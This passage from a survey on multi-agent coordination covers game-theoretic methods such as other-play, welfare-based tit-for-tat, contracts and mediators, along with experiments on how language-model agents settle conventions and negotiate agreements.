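Repetition helps because the first match gives one agent its favourite, which distinguishes the two without labels. From then on, they could alternate or repeat the first match forever. Before play begins, each agent expects the same reward from either plan, so other-play ranks the plans equally, as in the ties that Treutlein and colleagues describe. If one agent alternates while the other keeps making the same choice, they mismatch in half the rounds.

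In the asymmetric freight game, no relabelling or swap of players leaves the payoffs unchanged, so other-play has no symmetries to randomize over and reduces to self-play. If the developers train on total reward, the agents will choose B, but only because the developers have already chosen the utilitarian rule.

### Language models and the light switch

Language model agents can coordinate on the meaning of words as well as on the structure of a game. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps, mainly with a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees a cat or a dog that a wall hides from Bob. She can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, neither of which affects the score. She can also remove the wall, which loses 5 points, or end the game, which gains 1. Bob can guess the animal, which gains 10 points if he is right and loses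 10 if he is wrong, or stop, which gains half a point. The players share all gains and losses.

With a shared code, the light earns 10. Strangers can't know whether "on" means cat or dog, so Alice does best to remove the wall, which reliably earns 10 − 5 = 5. When Hayler and colleagues paired different models, the scores were well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat, which worked with copies of itself and failed with others. In one game, its written reasoning described the choice as arbitrary and then treated it as natural, while GPT-5.2 treated the opposite code as natural.

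Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made the results worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75 per cent of cases to removing it in about 5 per cent. It now turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light.

Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs to play both roles. Some programs put cat before dog and on before off, so they paired cat with on and dog with off. Others treated off as 0 and on as 1, which reversed the code. Alphabetical order isn't dependable across languages either, because in German the dog (*Hund*) comes before the cat (*Katze*).

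As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues propose a *coordination-friendly definition*, a short text that all developers add to their agents' prompts. Their handwritten version tells an agent to avoid conventions that have an equivalent alternative and role assignments that the players could swap. The table gives results for two models, each playing both roles. A game counts as a failure if its total reward is at or below the threshold Hayler and colleagues set for that task.

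| Game | Model | Score without definition | Score with | Failures without | Failures with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.75 | 5.00 | 53% | 0% |
| Cat & Dog | GPT-5.2 | 4.50 | 5.00 | 9% | 0% |
| Ten rounds of signalling | Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.8 | 50.0 | 4% | 0% |
| Ten rounds of signalling | GPT-5.2 | 82.7 | 50.0 | 16% | 0% |
| Fragile bridge | Grok 4.1 Fast | −149.7 | −15.9 | 14% | 30% |
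| Fragile bridge | GPT-5.2 | −13.0 | −13.7 | 10% | 10% |

The definition solved Cat & Dog but made agents too cautious elsewhere. In the ten-round game, agents can establish a code early and use it for the remaining rounds, but with the definition they paid to reveal the answer in every round. On the bridge, which collapses if both players stay on it too long, some pairs waited for each other to go first.

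Most of these models date from late 2025. In a smaller test of newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

All the games in the study have shared rewards, and several have a safe option like removing the wall. Bach or Stravinsky has neither. In any match, one agent insists and the other yields. Because they could swap those roles, agents following the handwritten definition would avoid both matches.

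### When the principles themselves differ

Shuffling labels and avoiding arbitrary codes can't help agents that disagree for a reason. Stastny and colleagues tested this case by training agents separately on different welfare functions. Their main algorithm adapts *approximate Markov tit-for-tat*, which Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich introduced in 2017. The original maximises total reward, whereas the adapted version accepts any welfare function:

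1. The developer chooses a welfare function and trains a pair of policies to maximise it. The agent will use one of them and expects its partner to behave like the other.
2. The developer also trains a punishment policy that makes the partner's reward as low as possible.
3. During play, the agent compares what its partner earned from each action with what it would have earned by cooperating.
4. If the partner has gained too much by departing from the cooperative policy, the agent punishes it for a limited time. It simulates 20 steps ahead to work out how long.

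Stastny and colleagues used two welfare functions. One was total reward, and the other was total reward minus a penalty for the gap between the agents' running scores. They also tested LOLA, which shapes a partner's learning and has no explicit welfare function. The agents played four games:

| Game | Temptation to cheat | Disagreement over terms |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | No |
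| Coins | Yes | No |
| Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | No | Yes |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coins | Yes | Yes |

In the last game, which is new, two coins appear at a time. The agents can collect the "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and only the agent of the matching colour can collect the "disagreement coin". Total reward is highest if they always take the cooperation coin, but one agent gains more from it than the other. A welfare function that penalises inequality therefore lets the disadvantaged agent take a disagreement coin from time to time.

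Scoring the results was difficult because any single measure of welfare would favour one side of the dispute. Stastny and colleagues therefore scored each outcome π by whichever welfare function w in the experiment rated it most highly:

score = max over w of [w(π) − w(breakdown)] / [best possible w − w(breakdown)]

In the asymmetric freight game, (4, 1) scores 1 because it has the largest total. If the penalty for inequality is large enough, (2, 2) also scores 1. Constant mismatching counts as a breakdown and scores 0. A low score therefore means the agents failed by both principles.

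In the two games without disagreement over terms, separately trained agents generally cooperated. In the two bargaining games, scores in cross-play fell slightly when agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. LOLA agents had no explicit principle to disagree about, but they also had trouble in the asymmetric game. Different training runs ended at different efficient matches, so agents from different runs could mismatch.

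In the bargaining version of Coins, scores depend heavily on which principle each agent holds. The table includes flexible agents that accept both principles.

| First agent accepts | Second agent: total reward | Second agent: less inequality | Second agent: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The same two principles score 0.12 or 0.92 depending on which agent holds which, probably because they clash only when each agent holds the principle that favours it. If the advantaged agent is willing to let its partner take extra coins and the partner doesn't want them, neither has anything to punish. But in the freight game, the agents also mismatch when each tries to give the other its preferred format.

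The score was also low because some agents treated a partner's extra coins as cheating and punished the partner, even though it was following a reasonable principle. In the freight game, by contrast, an agent that fails to match its partner gains nothing, so the partner detects no cheating and has no response to the disagreement.

Stastny and colleagues discarded some training runs, including those where agents trained on total reward in the asymmetric game learned the egalitarian outcome. They also chose training settings based on self-play results. The exact scores therefore depend on these choices, but the contrast between the two kinds of game fits the payoff tables, where two reasonable principles lead to different actions.

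### The price of flexibility

The flexible agents in the last row and column of the table are *norm-adaptive*, meaning they can follow different norms in different circumstances. Each has a list of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one of them. If its partner appears to be following another reasonable welfare function, the agent draws again from its list. It punishes only behaviour that looks like cheating. In these experiments, coordination broke down only when the two agents' lists had no welfare function in common.

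In the freight example, a utilitarian Row always chooses B and an egalitarian Column always chooses S, so both get zero in every round. If each instead accepts both principles and picks one at random each round until they match, they have a 1/2 chance of matching in any round, and the first match comes in the second round on average. That match is equally likely to be on B or S, so ignoring the rounds before it, Row expects 3 a round and Column 1.5, as with a fair coin.

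If only Row is flexible, the first match still comes in the second round on average, but it is always on S. If only Column is flexible, the first match is always on B. Each developer therefore chooses between a flexible agent and one that insists on the principle that favours it. The table shows the long-run rewards per round.

| | Column flexible | Column insists |
|---|---|---|
| Row flexible | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
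| Row insists | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The agents' disagreement over formats has become a game of Chicken between their developers over whose agent should be flexible. Each developer does better if its agent insists on its format when the other's agent is flexible, and is flexible when the other's agent insists.

Flexibility is still valuable. If the developers choose independently at random, in equilibrium each builds a flexible agent with probability 2/3. Both agents then insist in one case out of nine, and the developers expect 8/3 and 4/3 a round, twice what the agents would get by randomising between formats in every round.

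An agent can also be flexible but biased. Suppose Row draws B nine times in ten while Column draws evenly. They match as quickly as before, but 90 per cent of the time they match on B, which favours Row. The same bias makes Row slower to match with a Column that always chooses S, taking ten rounds on average instead of two.

Stastny and colleagues derive a limit on how far any design can avoid this trade-off. Suppose each principle's pair of policies is an equilibrium and each agent follows the principle that favours it. Column can't get more than 1 against Row's utilitarian policy, because otherwise it would have a reason to abandon the utilitarian equilibrium. Likewise, Row can't get more than 2 against Column's egalitarian policy. If Row's policy is flexible enough to give a stubborn Column a payoff of 2, a utilitarian Column would gain by becoming stubborn, so the utilitarian pair is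 no longer an equilibrium. A policy that coordinates efficiently with many kinds of partner can therefore be exploited by some of them.

Experiments with language models fit the first half of this trade-off. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), two simulated drivers with aggressive objectives agreed about 30 per cent of the time, while two with fair objectives agreed at least 99 per cent. Pairs with one of each fell in between. Agreement rates don't show which driver got the better terms, so a fair driver may have secured some agreements by giving way.

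### Learning whether a partner will give way

An agent could avoid giving in too easily if it could learn whether its partner's refusal was final. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that such learning can't always succeed, even when the partner would cooperate with an agent that played some fixed strategy.

In their simplest example, a learner meets an unforgiving partner. The learner chooses B or S and gets 2 if the partner makes the same choice and 0 if it makes the other. The partner also has a safe third option, which gives the learner 1 whatever the learner chooses. One kind of partner chooses B until the learner first picks S, then uses the safe option forever. Another kind chooses S until the learner first picks B, then does the same. The learner doesn't know which kind it has met, and its first move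 may end its chance of getting 2. If it chooses at random and then sticks to its choice, it averages 1.5, and no strategy guarantees more.

Forgiving partners can be hard to learn about too. Suppose a partner always makes the best reply to the learner's whole history of choices. If the learner has used B for 1,000 rounds and then tries S, the partner will keep choosing B until the learner has used S more often than B. A learner that gives up after 500 rounds will have earned nothing from S and may wrongly conclude that the partner would never accept it. A learner that has used B for longer also has to test S for longer.

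Loftin and Oliehoek's main theorem covers games with N options, in which players score 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. For every learning algorithm, there is a forgiving partner against which the learner's long-run average score falls short of the best fixed choice's score by at least about ½((N − 2)/N)². With ten options, the shortfall is at least about 0.32.

The proof constructs a partner that exploits the learner's weakness. If the learner eventually settles on one option, the partner plays randomly until the learner has probably settled. From then on, the partner matches only the option the learner was least likely to choose. If the learner never stops exploring, the partner cooperates only after the learner has kept to one option for longer than usual.

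The theorem is uninformative for games with only two options, where its bound is zero. It also assumes a partner built with complete knowledge of the learner, and some of these partners follow strategies that no computer could carry out. It is still unknown whether a practical algorithm could succeed against every practical partner of this kind.

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that partners adapt only when they have a reason to. For example, a partner might use a complicated strategy only if it expects to earn more than it would with a simpler one. This assumption would rule out many of the strange partners in the proofs, but not a freight agent that holds out for its own format, because holding out is profitable if enough other agents are flexible.

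### Agreeing on a principle before deployment

Developers could instead settle the principle themselves. *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* (Clifton and Riché, 2020 working draft) treats the choice of learning algorithm as a game between developers. A set of algorithms is a *learning equilibrium* if no developer would gain by deploying a different algorithm. This test is stricter than checking whether the agents' final policies are in equilibrium, because a developer might still gain by changing how its agent learns.

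In Clifton and Riché's construction, the developers first agree on a welfare function. The agents then learn in blocks of many steps. If the partner followed the agreed algorithm throughout the previous block, an agent spends the next one learning and then using the policy that maximises the agreed function. Otherwise it spends the block learning and using a punishment policy, then gives the partner another chance.

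Clifton and Riché proved that this is a learning equilibrium if the agents can check whether their partners are following the algorithm, the punishment leaves a cheat worse off than cooperation would, and several technical conditions hold. One of these conditions, which they consider unrealistic for many real settings, is that early events must not affect rewards forever.

The freight game meets the condition on punishment whichever principle the developers choose. By randomising, Column can hold Row's average to 4/3, and Row can hold Column's to 2/3. Each average is less than that player would get from a match on either B or S. The method can therefore enforce (4, 1) or (2, 2) equally well, but it doesn't help in choosing between them. Clifton and Riché leave that choice to the developers and use total reward in their own experiments.

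In those experiments, the agents had to infer whether their partners were cooperating. Each agent fitted two models to its partner's recent actions, one based on the assumption that the partner was learning to maximise total reward and one without that assumption. If the second model explained the actions clearly better, the agent punished its partner. Pairs of these agents learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and to take only their own coins in Coins. When one of these agents met an ordinary self-interested learner in Coins, it punished the learner successfully but did very badly itself.

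In Coins, it was also hard to tell cheating from harmless differences. An agent can often reach a coin by several equally good routes, and a partner that took an unexpected one looked like a cheat. Clifton and Riché avoided this by training the agents to keep their choices somewhat random. Because of this problem, even agents with the same welfare function may need a shared convention for choosing among policies that maximise it. For example, freight developers that agree on the Nash rule must also agree on a way to break the tie between the two formats, such as a lottery.

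If developers can't agree on a principle in advance, they might leave the choice to their agents. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to deliberate together, for instance about which axioms a fair bargain should satisfy. The agents wouldn't be limited to a fixed list, but they would still need compatible ways of ending a deliberation. A developer could also train its agent to argue for whichever axioms favour it.

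### A minimum payoff when agents disagree

Developers can also try to make disagreement less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that can read each other's code before acting. If their first choices would lead to a wasteful outcome, the agents can renegotiate to one that is better for both. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on what developers believe about each other, each developer prefers an agent that can renegotiate. The developers don't have to agree beforehand on a particular improvement.

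Each agent is then sure of at least the lowest payoff it could get in an efficient outcome. In the asymmetric freight game, that is 2 for Row and 1 for Column, so even two stubborn agents would get (2, 1) instead of (0, 0). They could average this by matching on B in a third of the rounds, on S in another third, and mismatching in the rest.

This protection narrows the trade-off by limiting what an agent gives up to be robust to a stubborn partner, but it also weakens the reason to compromise. In the developers' game of Chicken, replacing (0, 0) with (2, 1) means that Row gets 2 against a stubborn Column whether or not Row is flexible, and Column gets 1 against a stubborn Row either way. Neither developer can now lose by making its agent insist. If both agents insist and get only the guaranteed minimum, each earns less than it would expect if both were flexible (3 for Row and 1.5 for Column).

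## Punishment, contracts and mediators

Neither agent has a reason to leave a match in Bach or Stravinsky, because an agent that leaves gets nothing. Fairer arrangements often need enforcement. For example, if Row promises to pay Column for accepting format B, Row does better by keeping the money once the load has moved. Other agents can punish Row for cheating, or a contract can transfer the money automatically. The agents can also let a third party act for both of them.

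### Learning what the group punishes

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that work out a group's norms from whom its members punish. The agents keep their rewards and policies private, but every punishment is public. Each agent learns as follows:

1. Whenever one agent has another within range of its zapping beam, everyone receives the first agent's view of the scene and a record of whether it fired.
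2. From these records, each agent trains a *classifier*, a neural network that predicts whether the group would punish in a given scene.
3. An agent that fires gets a bonus if its classifier predicts punishment and a penalty, normally twice as large, if it doesn't.
4. The agent also learns from its ordinary game rewards, including any losses when others punish it.

The bonus leads agents to punish as the group already does, so a weak early pattern grows stronger.

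Vinitsky and colleagues tested this in a version of the berry game with 16 agents and three colours. Half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from other berries, half got twice as much from green, and none preferred blue. Agents took on the colour they had last planted and tended to turn grey after eating, so others could spot free-riders. A first hit froze an agent for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards took 10 points from it and removed it for another 25 steps.

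Over 20 runs, the leading colour covered more than half the field on average. The agents earned more than the same learners without a classifier, even after losses from punishment. They fired about as often as before, so the gain came from choosing different targets. Results were similar in a second game, where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean, although they punished more in that game.

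In that second game, agents that learned only from punishments they saw themselves did worse than agents with the public record, but better than ordinary learners. The classifier also had to stop learning early in training, because when it continued, rewards rose sharply and then fell back. This may be because the classifier forgets a rule once nobody breaks it, since it gets no new examples of violations.

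Some groups settled on planting blue berries. If agents happened to plant blue early on and punished free-riders, their classifiers learned to approve of planting blue, and the habit became stable. Under a blue field, both halves of the group earn the same per berry, but it is wasteful, because a red field would give half the agents twice as much per berry and the others no less.

### Practice in enforcing rules

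Agents also have to learn to enforce rules. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) found in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* that a pointless rule can help them learn this. Their agents ate berries worth 4 points each. Berries of one colour were poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate one, the value of later berries fell to 1 point. The delay made it hard for agents to connect the loss with its cause.

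Agents could punish one another with a beam that normally took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. Under a taboo, the other agents saw any agent that ate a forbidden berry change colour, and an agent that hit it with the beam gained 15 points instead of losing 20. The experimenters trained 15 populations of 12 agents under each of three conditions: no taboo, a taboo on the poisonous berry, and taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one.

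Agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo. The taboo also raised the group's total earnings, even though each punishment destroyed at least 20 points. Adding the pointless taboo raised earnings further in the middle of training. This further gain was statistically significant in three of ten periods, and in two of them after correcting for testing all ten.

Köster and colleagues explain this by a difference between enforcing and obeying rules. An agent chases and hits a rule-breaker the same way whatever the rule, but has to learn separately what each rule forbids. A second taboo therefore gave agents more practice at punishing, and with better enforcement, everyone learned to avoid the poison sooner. To check this, the researchers put single agents in an empty room with one object. Agents trained with both taboos were quicker to hit a rule-breaker and avoided the poisonous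 berry more. Among populations with only the useful taboo, those that did more punishing early in training spent less time poisoned later (correlation −0.79). With both taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and not statistically significant.

The experimenters chose the rules and rewarded agents for enforcing them, so the study doesn't show which rules a group would adopt. The agents learned how to enforce any rule whose violators are marked.

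### Fines can support any convention

The freight game shows that a sanction depends little on the merits of the rule it enforces. Suppose the two agents belong to a larger group that fines rule-breakers 3 points.

| The group fines | The only equilibrium | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Either agent for choosing S | Both choose B | 4, 1 |
| Either agent for choosing B | Both choose S | 2, 2 |
| Row for choosing S and Column for choosing B | Row chooses B, Column chooses S | 0, 0 |

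Under the last rule, Row would get 2 − 3 = −1 by switching to match Column, and Column would get 1 − 3 = −2 by switching to match Row, so both keep mismatching. Nobody breaks the rule in any of these equilibria, so the group never has to carry out a punishment, and a useless rule is no harder to enforce than a good one. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in some games their method might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

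Some agents also have to be willing to punish, and in both experiments the designers added a reward for doing so. A company whose agent is worse off for punishing, while every other company benefits, has a reason to remove that reward and leave punishment to others.

### Contracts that move rewards

Contracts avoid this problem by making the payments automatic. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, add a negotiation before the game:

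1. One agent proposes a contract, which specifies payments between the agents depending on the situation and what each agent does. The payments always add up to zero. They can include a payment for signing.
2. The other agents each accept or reject it. A single rejection cancels the contract, and they play the original game.
3. If everyone accepts, the agents play with the payments added to their rewards. They can still choose any action.

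In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Foerster and colleagues used, a lone defector gets 0 and its partner gets −3. Suppose a contract makes any defector pay its partner 1.5. A lone defector and its partner then get −1.5 each, and if both defect, their payments cancel out. Each agent therefore gets 0.5 more by cooperating, whatever its partner does. Both accept the contract because each expects −1 with it and −2 without it.

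Christoffersen and colleagues proved a general version of this result for *subgame-perfect* equilibria, in which no agent relies on a threat that it would not carry out. Under the following assumptions, every such equilibrium gives the largest possible total reward:

- All agents can see the full state of the game.
- Only one agent, fixed in advance, can propose a contract.
- Payments can depend on every combination of state and actions, and can be as large as R/(1 − γ), where R bounds the size of any reward in a single step and γ is the discount factor. No agent can earn more than this over a whole game, so payments on this scale can outweigh the temptation to deviate.

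If the next state always reveals who deviated, payments need only depend on states. The theorem describes equilibria and doesn't guarantee that learning agents will reach one.

It also gives the proposer all of the gain. The others will accept any contract that leaves them no worse off than rejecting it, so in equilibrium

proposer's reward = largest possible total − what the others would get without a contract

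Christoffersen and colleagues say that this doesn't matter in many settings, such as a fleet of robots coordinating on locations, but is clearly unfair in others. They suggest limiting the size of payments, which may reduce the total. Letting several agents propose isn't a simple remedy. The guarantee then fails because an agent may distort its play to get a better deal when another agent makes an offer.

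Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with contracts earned the largest total reward at every group size. Agents that could give each other reward, but could not commit to doing so, did much worse. In harder games such as Cleanup, ordinary reinforcement learning did poorly because agents had to judge contracts before they knew how to play under them. The researchers therefore split training into two stages. Agents first played under random contracts to learn what each was worth, and then learned which to propose and accept. In Harvest, Cleanup and a traffic game, this did at least as well as a single controller trained to maximise total reward, except in two-agent Harvest, where the agents had enough space that selfish learners did best.

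The traffic game shows how payments can help when agents' payoffs differ. An ambulance loses 100 points for every step it is delayed, and the cars ahead of it lose 1. Letting the ambulance through raises the total score but delays the cars, so without payment they have no reason to agree. With a contract, the ambulance can pay them to stay behind it.

However, agents in these experiments had little to negotiate, because the designers wrote the form of each contract by hand and left one number open, such as a payment of up to 0.2 for each piece of waste removed in Cleanup.

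### A contract for the freight agents

If the freight agents' rewards are money, they could sign a contract with two clauses. When both choose B, Row pays Column 1.5. When one chooses S and the other chooses B, the agent that chose S pays 2.5 to the agent that chose B.

| | Column: B | Column: S |
|---|---|---|
| Row: B | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| Row: S | −2.5, 2.5 | 2, 2 |

Each agent now does best by choosing B, whatever the other does. The two agents therefore choose B, which gives the largest total, 5, and an equal split. No lottery between the formats achieves both.

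Payments also settle part of the dispute over what is fair. A payment of t changes the rewards from a match on B to (4 − t, 1 + t), so the agents can divide the 5 units in any way. The game is then symmetric in Stastny and colleagues' sense, because swapping the two rewards in any division gives another possible division. Column gains whatever Row gives up, so the egalitarian, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules all divide the gain over the fallback equally. The utilitarian rule ranks all divisions equally, because the total is always 5.

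The size of the payment remains to be settled. The table shows how the range of acceptable payments depends on what would happen without a contract. A negative payment means that Column pays Row. In the table's middle columns, the proposer receives the whole gain, as in the theorem.

| Without a contract | Acceptable payments | Row proposes | Column proposes | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant mismatch (0, 0) | −1 to 4 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
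| Independent randomising (1.33, 0.67) | −0.33 to 2.67 | 4.33, 0.67 | 1.33, 3.67 | 2.83, 2.17 |
| Always S (2, 2) | 1 to 2 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Always B (4, 1) | 0 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |

If the agents would otherwise use S, the two extreme contracts give rewards of (3, 2) and (2, 3), the same as the two matches in ordinary Bach or Stravinsky. The agents now disagree about the payment instead of the format, with the same rewards at stake. If Row will pay no more than 1 and Column will accept no less than 2, they sign no contract. If they already use B every time, Row has no reason to pay, so an unfair convention that is already in place also determines the terms of any later contract.

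The contract also needs a common currency. A simulation can subtract points from one agent and add them to another, but if Column's reward counts punctual deliveries, Row has none to transfer. The companies could pay in money, but they would first have to agree on what a punctual delivery is worth, and Column's company would gain by exaggerating how much it loses by using B. Finally, someone trustworthy has to observe what each agent did and collect the payments.

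### Letting a mediator choose

A *mediator* is a program that acts for any agent that opts in, so it can sustain cooperation without payments. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) trained one alongside the agents it serves. Before acting, each agent chooses whether to commit to the mediator or play for itself. The mediator's actions can depend on which agents have committed.

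In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a lone defector gets 7 while its partner gets −5. The mediator cooperates on behalf of both agents if both commit, and defects on behalf of an agent that commits alone. An agent's reward then depends on both choices:

| Agent's choice | Partner defects | Partner cooperates | Partner commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 0 | 7 | 0 |
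| Cooperate | −5 | 2 | −5 |
| Commit | 0 | 7 | 2 |

Committing is never worse than either alternative. The mediator learned this strategy by maximising the total reward of the agents it acted for. Without the mediator, the agents cooperated less than 1 per cent of the time. When they could use it, each agent committed about 96 per cent of the time, and when both committed, the mediator cooperated on behalf of each about 98 per cent of the time.

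Larger groups were harder because an agent could stay outside and benefit from the others' cooperation. Ivanov and colleagues therefore trained the mediator under two constraints: an agent that joins must do at least as well as it would outside, and an agent that stays outside must do no better than it would by joining. In one game, three agents each decide whether to contribute a unit to a fund, which is doubled and shared equally. If the mediator always contributes for two agents that have joined, the third gets 4/3 by staying out and 1 by joining. The trained mediator contributed for such a pair about 77 per cent of the time, close to the 75 per cent at which staying out and joining give the same reward. In a group of ten, the constraints raised the average reward from under 1 per cent of the maximum to 83 per cent.

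Another game tested unequal payoffs. Two agents get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but the second agent can also sacrifice itself, which gives the first agent 5 and leaves the second with 0. A mediator that only maximised the total chose the sacrifice, so the second agent refused to commit. Under the constraints, the mediator chose mutual cooperation about 60 per cent of the time and the sacrifice about 40 per cent, and both agents committed at least 98 per cent of the time. This mixture gives them about 3.2 and 1.2, so the first agent gains about 2.2 over mutual defection and the second only about 0.2.

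Ivanov and colleagues describe the mediator as fair in the weak sense that no agent does worse by committing. Of the mixtures the second agent would accept, half and half has the largest total, but it gives that agent exactly the 1 it could get by refusing. As with the contract theorem, maximising the total leaves one party with nothing to gain from the agreement.

Longer commitments allow more deals. In a two-round game, cooperating gave the first agent −1 and the second agent 4 in round one, then gave each agent 2 in round two. When agents could commit to one round at a time, the first agent joined in round one about 1 per cent of the time. When it had to commit to both rounds or neither, it joined 99 per cent of the time, because −1 followed by 2 is a net gain.

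In the freight game, a mediator could choose B, choose S or toss a coin between them, all without payments. The requirement that joining be worthwhile does little to determine which. If refusing would lead to independent randomising, Column would accept a mediator that always chose B, since a payoff of 1 is more than 0.67. If refusing would lead to a match on S, Column would accept only a mediator that always chose S. The developers still have to choose the mediator's objective. Each developer might also offer a mediator that favours its own agent, and if the agents commit to different mediators, neither mediator can act for both.

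### Language models that negotiate contracts

Language model agents can read a contract or a mediator's plan without special training. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, pairing every model with every other. All of them defected in the single-round games. The study then tried repeating the games, showing each player its partner's record, adding a mediator and allowing contracts. Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation. Repetition worked much less well when partners changed. Cooperation also became more common in a simulated population where models with higher payoffs spread, so these mechanisms may survive competition between self-interested developers.

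However, players have less to disagree about in social dilemmas than in the freight game. Tewolde and colleagues also proved that each mechanism can sustain any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. The players may therefore still have many enforceable agreements to choose from.

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let models bargain over the terms of a contract when one player needs the agreement more. Two copies of the same model cross a small board of red and blue squares, and each move uses up a chip that matches the colour of the square entered. Red starts with red chips and Blue with blue chips. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player that doesn't reach it gets nothing. On the 40 asymmetric boards, Red can reach the goal without help but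 Blue can't.

At first the players could only promise to pay for each other's later moves. The six models, all from 2025, did not keep an average of 32 per cent of these promises when they fell due, though sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B. On every asymmetric board, every model left at least one player earning no more than it could alone.

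Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract listing the squares each would pay for on the other's behalf. A program made the payments automatically. The players' combined reward rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum across all boards. On boards where each needed the other, both finished in 79 per cent of games, compared with 61 per cent without a contract. When another model instead enforced a plain-language agreement by reading the players' conversation, both finished in only 46 per cent of games. These agreements covered about as many squares as the contracts, but players who had them made fewer of the extra trades they still needed, often on the grounds that the agreement was enough.

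On the asymmetric boards, the payments for squares raised Blue's average reward by 68 per cent but did not significantly change Red's. The fairness of this result is hard to judge, partly because of the scoring. Red can earn 70 points alone and Blue none, but together they can earn 140. Equal rewards would give each player 70, leaving Red with no gain, while equal gains would give Red 105 and Blue 35. About half the contracts on these boards had each player pay for the same number of squares, although only Blue needed help.

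The same models on the same boards tended towards equal terms when they bargained over squares, but towards one-sided terms when contracts transferred points instead. Under these contracts, each player could promise to hand over up to 20 of its own points if it reached the goal. On 39 per cent of the asymmetric boards, only one player was due to receive any points. Red did especially well with take-it-or-leave-it offers, which gained it a net 7.4 points on average.

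## Conventions among language model agents

Language model agents can also settle on a shared way of acting without a contract or a mediator. In the experiments below, the models' weights stay fixed, so an agent can learn during a game only from the text it reads, which usually includes a record of earlier rounds. Some games last a single round, so there are no earlier rounds to learn from. The first experiments mostly use games in which both agents receive the same reward whenever their choices match.

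### The naming game

Since the 1990s, researchers have used the *naming game* to study how a group can arrive at a shared word with nobody in charge. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with groups of 24 copies of the same language model. Each meeting goes as follows:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
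2. Each agent sees ten letters in a freshly shuffled order, with a record of its last five meetings: what it chose, what its partner chose and how many points it got.
3. Each agent names a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. The program adds the result to both records and picks another pair.

The instructions told each agent to maximise its own points, given how its partner behaved. They didn't mention a group, so no agent had a reason to seek general agreement. Yet groups of Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents each settled on a single letter. Groups of 200 agents also converged, as did groups choosing among all 26 letters.

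Some letters became the convention more often than others, even where individual agents had no measurable preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a version with only two letters, Q and M. The table shows how Llama 3.1 responded to different records.

| What the agent remembers | Chance that it picks M next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% |
| One mismatch, in which its partner picked M | 95% |
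| One mismatch, in which its partner picked Q | 0.5% |
| Two mismatches, in which its partners picked Q, then M | 85% |
| Two mismatches, in which its partners picked M, then Q | 55% |

After one mismatch, an agent nearly always switches to its partner's letter. If both agents do this, they swap letters, and the number of agents using each letter stays the same. Swapping alone therefore can't produce agreement. The group comes to agree because of how agents respond to longer records. In the last row, an agent that treated the letters alike would pick M only 15 per cent of the time, but Llama 3.1 slightly favoured M even though its latest partner had chosen Q. M then became a little more common, agents matched on it more often, and its lead grew. A developer who tested an agent with no record would have found no bias, because its first choice was close to even.

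Flint Ashery and colleagues next tested how firmly a group holds its convention. To groups that had already agreed on one letter, they added *committed* agents, which always used the other letter. Once there were enough committed agents, everyone else switched. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent with Llama 2. Fewer committed agents could overturn the letter that the model was less inclined to adopt, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned that letter without any.

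A committed agent has the same advantage as a driver in Chicken who locks the steering wheel. A company might move a population to its own format by deploying a few agents that always use it. The number needed seems to depend on the model's biases, which are unrelated to what each format costs.

### Learned behaviour or memorised results

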